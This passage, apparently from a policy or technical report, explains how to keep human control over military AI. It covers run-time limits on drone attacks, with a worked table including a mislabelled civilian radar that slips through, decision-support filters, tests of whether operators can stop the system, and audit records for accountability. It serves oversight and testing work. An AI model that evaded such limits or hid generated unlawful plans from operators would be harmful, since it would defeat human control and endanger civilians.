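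### Limits while the system is running

No test covers every situation, so engineers can add a run-time limit, which is a separate check on each action just before the system carries it out. Commanders first define the set of permitted actions, and a program then blocks any proposed action outside it. The program doesn't need to judge whether a tactic is good, so it can be much simpler than the learning system and easier to test.

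Suppose commanders allow an unmanned aircraft to attack radar vehicles inside a marked area between 06:00 and 06:30, using no more than two missiles. The check requires the uncertainty in the target's position to be no more than 100 metres.

| Proposed attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicle well inside the area at 06:12, first missile | allowed | meets every condition |
| The same vehicle at 06:34 | blocked | too late |
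| Radar vehicle at 06:15, position known only to within 300 metres | blocked | might be outside the area |
| Third radar vehicle at 06:20, after two missiles | blocked | no missiles left in the allowance |
| Civilian weather radar at 06:25, which the software labels a military radar vehicle | allowed | the check relies on the wrong label |

Limits on time, area and the number of missiles are fairly easy to enforce because a clock, a navigation system and a counter can measure them. A limit on the kind of target is only as reliable as the software that identifies it. The navigation system can be wrong, especially if an enemy sends it false signals, so the weapon should check its position against a second source where possible.

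Engineers must also decide what the system does after a limit blocks an action. An aircraft can usually fly home, but blocking a turn while it is evading a missile could destroy the aircraft the limit was meant to protect. The tests must therefore include the fallback. Testers should also count the good actions that the limit blocks, because crews may switch off a check that interrupts them too often.

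A decision-support system can use a similar check. It might remove any plan that routes an attack through a hospital on the no-strike list and notify the officer of the removal. Otherwise, the officer would not learn that the program had generated a plan for an unlawful attack, and might keep trusting the program.

### Evidence of control

A statement that a person makes the final decision is not evidence that the person controls the system. Before buying or fielding the system, an armed force could require results from exercises in which the intended operators use the actual system at the pace expected in war. The results should show whether the operators have enough time and information to make decisions, whether they can stop the system, and whether investigators could later reconstruct what happened.

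Evaluators should measure how much time operators have for each proposal in the busiest periods, because an overall average can hide rushed decisions. If 90 proposals get 66 seconds each and ten that arrive in a burst get six seconds each, the average is 60 seconds, and the ten in the burst may well be the most dangerous.

Testers can check whether operators have enough information by planting wrong recommendations and giving one group unlimited time to find them. If this group can't find the errors, the screen doesn't show the necessary evidence, and a slower pace won't help. If this group finds them but operators working at normal speed don't, the problem is probably time or workload.

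Testers should separately check whether operators can stop the system, by ordering it to stop at unexpected moments and with the radio link jammed. They should record how many orders take effect before the system fires, not just how many the operator sends. Operators also need the authority to stop the system, because a working stop button is of little use if they must first get a senior officer's approval or expect punishment for every attack they cancel.

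Records are necessary because several people may share responsibility for a bad attack. An officer who relies in good faith on a wrong recommendation may not have committed a war crime, since such crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough. The state can still be responsible, because its responsibility does not depend on an individual's guilt. Investigators may also find that a developer hid a known fault, that a commander used the system outside its tested conditions, or that an officer approved the attack without reading the warning.

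To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know which version was running, what the operator saw, how long the operator had to decide, which limits were in force and who approved the attack. They also need a saved copy of that version with its data, because a later version might give a sound answer in the same situation, and they could not then reproduce the fault that led to the attack.
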